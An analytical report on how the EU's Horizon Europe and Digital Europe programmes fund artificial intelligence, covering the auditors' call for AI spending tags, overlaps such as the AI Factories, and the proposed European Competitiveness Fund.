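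These amounts may overlap, and two of them include a lot of non-AI spending, so adding them wouldn't give a 2026 figure comparable to the €1.6 billion.

The European Commission aims to double Horizon Europe's yearly AI funding to over €3 billion, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). The Commission gives 2028 as the target year, just after Horizon Europe's last budget year. It also plans to spend up to €600 million from Horizon Europe on access to AI Gigafactories for scientists and start-ups, the same amount Digital Europe had committed to cloud, data and AI in its first four years.

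### The dispute over tagging and indicators

The European Court of Auditors asked the Commission to tag AI spending across the whole EU budget, using the same criteria at the planning stage and while projects are running. It also asked for measurable AI targets and indicators, with regular checks on progress. The deadline for both was the end of 2025. The auditors thought better coordination and monitoring could help the Commission avoid paying for the same work twice and find areas that lack investment.

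The European Commission refused both requests. On tagging, it pointed out that the agreement between the EU institutions accompanying the seven-year budget names climate, biodiversity and gender equality as the priorities whose spending the EU must track. The Commission argued that tracking takes a great deal of work and that it can't track a new priority unless the programme laws guarantee the data. It said it would also have to ask more of the organisations that receive or manage the money, when it was trying to reduce their paperwork.

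The Commission argued that both programmes already had enough indicators and that AI was changing too fast for special AI indicators to stay relevant. Horizon Europe collects data on publications and patents, and three of Digital Europe's fourteen main indicators concern AI.

The argument about paperwork is strongest for regional funds, which national and regional authorities help to run. It is weaker for Digital Europe, which had 601 grant and procurement projects by the end of 2024, many of which the Commission manages directly. Tagging these would be a small task compared with the tagging the Commission already does for Horizon Europe.

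Torrecillas Jodar and Nepelski also show that a rough count need not burden the recipients. They used two AI models to classify 406 new calls based on the call texts, then corrected the results by hand with help from Commission experts. They suggest that policymakers could benefit from doing this kind of tracking routinely. Their method covers planned budgets, though, so it can't replace data on where the money went.

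The existing indicators do not fill the gap either. Digital Europe's three AI indicators measure investment in the testing facilities, their use, and the resulting uptake of AI. They leave out the hubs and data spaces, which have larger budgets. Patent data are more useful, but only if someone can identify the AI projects. Science|Business reported that the auditors did this for Horizon 2020 and found 0.65 patent applications per €10 million of AI grants, compared with 0.87 for the programme as a whole.

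The member states' governments sided with the Commission on tagging but only partly on indicators. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), ministers wanted more effort put into commercialising project results rather than more monitoring work for recipients. They agreed with the auditors that measurable targets and indicators were necessary, provided these created no extra burden, and asked the Commission to review whether any should be specific to AI. They also agreed that the 2018 investment targets could no longer serve as a benchmark. The Commission had already accepted this and promised to work out a new target from data on public and private investment.

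## Where the programmes overlap and what observers found unclear

The auditors wanted the Commission to tag AI spending partly so that it could avoid paying for the same work twice. People who say that Horizon Europe and Digital Europe overlap may mean this duplication, a planned hand-over or joint funding, and only the duplication wastes money. In a hand-over, Digital Europe puts into use something that researchers developed with Horizon money, as legislators wanted from the start. In joint funding, the two programmes pay for different parts of one scheme, which is sensible when the scheme needs both equipment and research.

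It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a later grant builds on an earlier one or repeats it, because the subject, the organisations and even the wording of the project titles may be the same. Comparing what each grant paid for helps. In the cancer-imaging case, the later grant paid for a network linking collections of scans. If both grants had paid for training a similar model on the same scans, the later one would have added little except perhaps a check on the earlier result.

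Supercomputing is another clear example of Horizon research being handed over to Digital Europe. In a series of projects from DEEP to DEEP-SEA, Horizon-funded teams wrote software components that let one application run across different parts of a supercomputer. According to the European Commission, these components are going into machines such as JUPITER at Jülich in Germany. Digital Europe helped to pay for JUPITER, which was the first computer in the EU to pass a billion billion calculations per second. The division between the programmes is clear in this case, but less so for some AI schemes.

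### AI Factories: one scheme, two budgets

An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help start-ups, small firms and researchers use it. The EU selected seven in December 2024, six in March 2025 and another six that October. Smaller sites called antennas, some outside the EU, give national AI communities secure remote access to the supercomputers.

Both programmes fund the AI factories. According to the European Commission, Digital Europe supports buying and upgrading the AI computers, while Horizon Europe funds setting up and running the factories and aligning European and national initiatives. By this description, the two budgets cover different items and do not duplicate each other. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking draws on both programmes, so a single body can see what each one pays for.

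In the AI Factories, the split between the programmes doesn't follow the line between research and deployment. Buying a supercomputer and running a centre that helps small firms use it are both deployment, yet Horizon Europe, the research programme, pays for the centre. Based on the programmes' legal purposes, Digital Europe would probably pay for most of both. The AI Factories are therefore a misleading guide to what each programme does. There may be practical reasons for the arrangement, since researchers also use the factories and Digital Europe lost part of its supercomputing money in 2023.

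Dividing a scheme by item also helps avoid double funding. Digital Europe used to allow projects to combine its grants with money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, and 48 grants to innovation hubs and five to testing facilities were combined in this way. Some projects used a pro-rata method, in which each fund paid a share of the same costs. According to the European Commission, the European Court of Auditors regards this as double funding, even if the shares do not exceed the full cost. Digital Europe has not supported the combination since 2024. The dispute was not about Horizon Europe, but it suggests why two programmes can more easily fund separate items in the same scheme than split the cost of a single item.

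### Generative AI and the Apply AI calls

GenAI4EU, the Commission's initiative for bringing generative AI into European industry and public services, draws on both programmes. The Apply AI Strategy also has calls in both. The supercomputing undertaking holds the whole budget for the AI Factories, but no single body does so for GenAI4EU or the Apply AI Strategy, so how their funding is divided depends more on how officials write each call.

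The European Commission says the two programmes fund different types of work. Horizon Europe pays for improving AI systems and building them into robots and industrial automation, such as in car manufacturing, while Digital Europe pays for testing products and using AI in public administration and health. For example, a company might have a model meant to let a factory robot handle unfamiliar parts. Research into whether the model can work would fall under Horizon Europe. Once the company has a product, it can use a Digital Europe testing facility.

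Both programmes cover the stages in between. The new cross-sector testing facility will take products at readiness levels 6 to 8, and a Horizon Europe innovation action can demonstrate products at the same levels. A trial in a working factory could therefore fit either programme. The two grants would duplicate each other only if they paid for the same trial. If the Horizon Europe project built the product and the facility tested it independently, the grants would complement each other.

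The hardest case to classify is probably the Digital Europe pilot of AI-based image screening in medical centres. The law assigns "piloting" to Horizon Europe, but Digital Europe, a deployment programme, funds this pilot. A screening tool that works may still fail to spread if clinics don't know how to fit it into a radiologist's day, so a pilot that gets more clinics to use the tool can be defended as deployment. But the pilot will also record how many tumours the tool finds and how many false alarms it raises in ordinary practice, which is new knowledge of the kind a research project would publish.

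Whether the pilot repeats earlier work depends on what the clinics already know about the tool. An earlier trial in two university hospitals would not make a pilot in small regional clinics redundant, since the machines, patients and staff experience may all differ. A further trial in the same two hospitals would need a stronger justification. Someone has to compare the tasks and expected results, because a call's title and work programme are not enough to identify duplication. The comparison is easier if one office has both sets of documents.

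### How much the programmes are connected

The Commission's interim evaluation provides the broadest evidence, but its figures cover Digital Europe as a whole, and those for AI alone may differ.

Many organisations take part in both programmes. The European Commission counted 1,601 with grants from both, or 46% of the organisations with Digital Europe grants. The overlap was 51% with Horizon 2020, 25% with Erasmus+, the EU's education programme, and 3% with the programme for telecommunications and other networks.

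The 46% would include a university with one grant to study an algorithm and another to teach hospital staff to use it, but also a university with two grants on unrelated subjects. The Commission warns that shared participants do not prove that projects benefit from one another, and they don't prove duplication either. The figure does show that Digital Europe relies heavily on organisations familiar with EU research funding, although more than half of those it supports had no Horizon Europe grant.

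The evaluators then looked more closely at 130 Digital Europe projects and found that 40%, or about 52, had real links with another programme, either at the same time or one after the other. The share among all Digital Europe projects could well be lower, because the evaluators had chosen projects that shared participants with other programmes and whose applications already mentioned links. The links could be with Horizon Europe, Horizon 2020, Erasmus+ or the networks programme, so the 40% cannot be taken as the share of Digital Europe projects that carry Horizon Europe research into use.

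The survey answers suggest a similar pattern. Of 477 grant holders, 41% said that their work built directly on activities under other EU programmes. When they applied, 90% had explained how their project would create such connections. Applicants have good reason to promise connections to the people who score their proposals, and many of these promises seem to produce little. The survey answers and the 130 projects are different samples, so the gap is only a rough indication. Contact with officials also tends to come late. In a separate survey, about 40% of respondents had discussed possible links with the Commission or other authorities before their project started, and 63% did so once it was running.

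When asked whether Digital Europe fitted with other EU funding, 38.9% of respondents said it was fully coherent and about 30% said it was partly so. The rest gave other answers, which may include having no opinion. This is lukewarm support, but the question covered EU funding in general. A respondent could have given a low rating because they struggled to combine regional funding with a Digital Europe grant, even if they had no complaint about Horizon Europe.

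### Who coordinates, and where a firm should go

In their 2024 report, the auditors complained that many bodies managed the EU's AI funding, that no body coordinated them, and that firms had no single entry point. Their example of poor coordination was three taxonomies of AI (schemes for sorting AI into types) that different parts of the EU had drawn up without consulting each other. Digital Europe was not involved in any of the three, so the example supports the general complaint about coordination but is not evidence that Horizon Europe and Digital Europe fund the same things.

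The Commission replied that it spreads the money deliberately because AI is relevant to every field. This is partly right, since officials who deal with hospitals are better placed to judge a medical AI call than a central AI office that has never run a health project. But the auditors also asked who keeps an overview, and the reply does not answer that. A coordinating body could keep one without changing who spends the money.

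The European Commission lists working groups that coordinate across its departments, including a "Sherpa Group" that brings together the services involved in Digital Europe and the executive agency that manages many of its grants. Commission officials also sit on the governing boards of the joint undertakings. Still, people consulted for the evaluation found the mixture of direct management and outside bodies fragmented, citing cybersecurity, where one body runs the skills projects and another runs most of the rest. They also wanted a common strategy for Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and the European Innovation Council, so that projects could move from research to deployment without a gap.

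Committees of officials do little to help a firm that doesn't know where to apply. The Commission planned to make the innovation hubs the single access point to EU support for AI by mid-2026. The hubs' new help desks and referrals are a step in that direction, but it is unclear whether the hubs were working as the single access point by then. A hub can direct a small firm to a test site or a course, but a consortium that wants a grant still has to find the right call on the EU's Funding and Tenders Portal. First-time applicants and small organisations in particular found the portal hard to use. Digital Europe also has national contact points to advise applicants, but the network dates only from 2023 and had no EU funding until September 2024.

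### What participants asked for

At a workshop on the evaluation's findings, participants asked the Commission to state the two programmes' separate missions clearly, research for Horizon Europe and deployment for Digital Europe. They also asked for joint or phased calls that would combine the two. A clear boundary matters more in a phased call than in a separate one. The funded team would have to know when the research ends, because from then on the EU would usually pay only half the costs.

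Participants also wanted call texts to define eligible activities and funding conditions consistently. Applicants were generally fairly satisfied with how the Commission described its calls, and 60% of grant holders found the rules for calculating costs clear, while 18% did not. There was more uncertainty about funding from other sources. Some small firms assumed that their size always entitled them to a higher funding rate, but this is true only for certain actions. Others could not find out which ministry was responsible for national co-funding, and in rare cases approval took up to 22 months.

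Applying to Digital Europe also takes more work than applying to Horizon Europe. The European Commission estimates that a proposal's coordinator spends 3.1 to 3.9 person-months on it, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 in Horizon Europe. Only 41% of respondents thought the effort was in proportion to their chances. However, about 49% of Digital Europe proposals succeed, compared with 13–15% in Horizon Europe. Dividing effort by success rate gives roughly six to eight person-months of a coordinator's time for each successful Digital Europe proposal, and 12 to 17 for Horizon Europe. The complaint about effort is therefore fair for a single application but not for the system as a whole. The success rate is high partly because few consortia can meet the detailed requirements and find the matching money, so others never apply.

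Open Future, a think tank, objects more fundamentally that both programmes follow fashions in technology. Grant holders complained of nearly the opposite, that seven-year programmes are too slow for digital technology. The Commission considers it a strength that Digital Europe was flexible enough to absorb three large changes of direction in one budget period, for semiconductors, cybersecurity and AI computing. A hub or data space that lost money to the latest priority may instead see these changes as following fashion. The disagreement is partly about what Digital Europe should be good at. Shared infrastructure needs steady money for years, while a programme meant to spread generative AI would be useless if it had to wait for the next seven-year budget.

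### The proposed European Competitiveness Fund

In July 2025 the Commission proposed to replace much of this structure from 2028. Its European Competitiveness Fund would pool 14 existing instruments, and the title of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report on the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025) lists the Digital Europe regulation among the laws to be repealed. Digital Europe would end as a separate programme, and Digital Leadership, one of the fund's four policy windows, would take over its role and support digital technology from research to large-scale deployment. Horizon Europe would keep its own regulation but be closely linked to the fund.

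ERA Portal Austria's *Council agrees its position on European Competitiveness Fund* (2026) reports that the main change for applicants would be a single rulebook and application gateway. The European Commission also wants more loans and equity, more freedom to change priorities, and permission for projects funded by another programme to receive money from the fund too. These changes would address several of the complaints about Digital Europe. Participants at a conference held under Denmark's presidency of the Council similarly concluded that the EU should merge its programmes for digital deployment and simplify the rules.

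The boundary between research and deployment would remain but shift. Under the Council's draft for the next Horizon Europe, the programme would also carry out the collaborative research under the European Competitiveness Fund's policy windows. An AI project in the Digital Leadership window might therefore start under Horizon Europe and continue under the fund. This could make the hand-over smoother, but it also raises the question of whether those responsible for industrial policy or those responsible for science would choose the research topics.

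In January 2026, members of the European Parliament's industry and research committee agreed that Horizon Europe had to be separate from the European Competitiveness Fund, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to separate Horizon Europe framework programme from European Competitiveness Fund*. Christian Ehler, who leads the Parliament's work on the regulation, called the Commission's proposal "unfinished". A month later, national research ministers also asked for a clearer link between the two, as Agence Europe's *European ministers want to extend Horizon Europe framework programme* reports. The committee has since proposed a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on Horizon Europe's priorities and help draft its calls. By contrast, the position agreed by national governments would give them a central role in the fund, according to Science|Business' *Council agreement on Competitiveness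 Fund would give EU governments a central role*.

Speed is also disputed. Science|Business reports that the Parliament's lead negotiators on the fund consider the present procedures too rigid for digital technology because preparing a work programme often takes more than a year. Their draft adds a section called Agile Digital Leadership, with less detailed work programmes. This might suit generative AI, but officials also use call texts to define what counts as research and what counts as deployment, and applicants were already asking for more precision.

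The Council adopted partial positions on the European Competitiveness Fund on 16 June 2026 and on Horizon Europe ten days later. The fund's final budget and detailed rules depend on the agreement on the whole EU budget for 2028–2034, according to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on position on European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026).

The Parliament's committee voted on the fund on 10 November, although in June the Council had expected the vote on 10 September. The committee backed the fund by 61 votes to 13, with 12 abstentions, and asked for €264.35 billion instead of the Commission's €234.3 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). These amounts also cover defence, energy and other fields, so they aren't comparable with Digital Europe's €8 billion. On the same day the committee asked for €200 billion for Horizon Europe, where the Commission had proposed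 €175 billion. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) adds that talks on Horizon Europe can start only when the governments have a mandate that includes overall funding levels.

The committee's mandate for the fund was due to go before the full Parliament at its session of 23–26 November. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists the negotiations on the 2028–2034 budget, including new sources of revenue for the EU, among that session's main debates. The current programmes end at the close of 2027, so the two sides have about a year to agree on the money and the rules and prepare the first calls.
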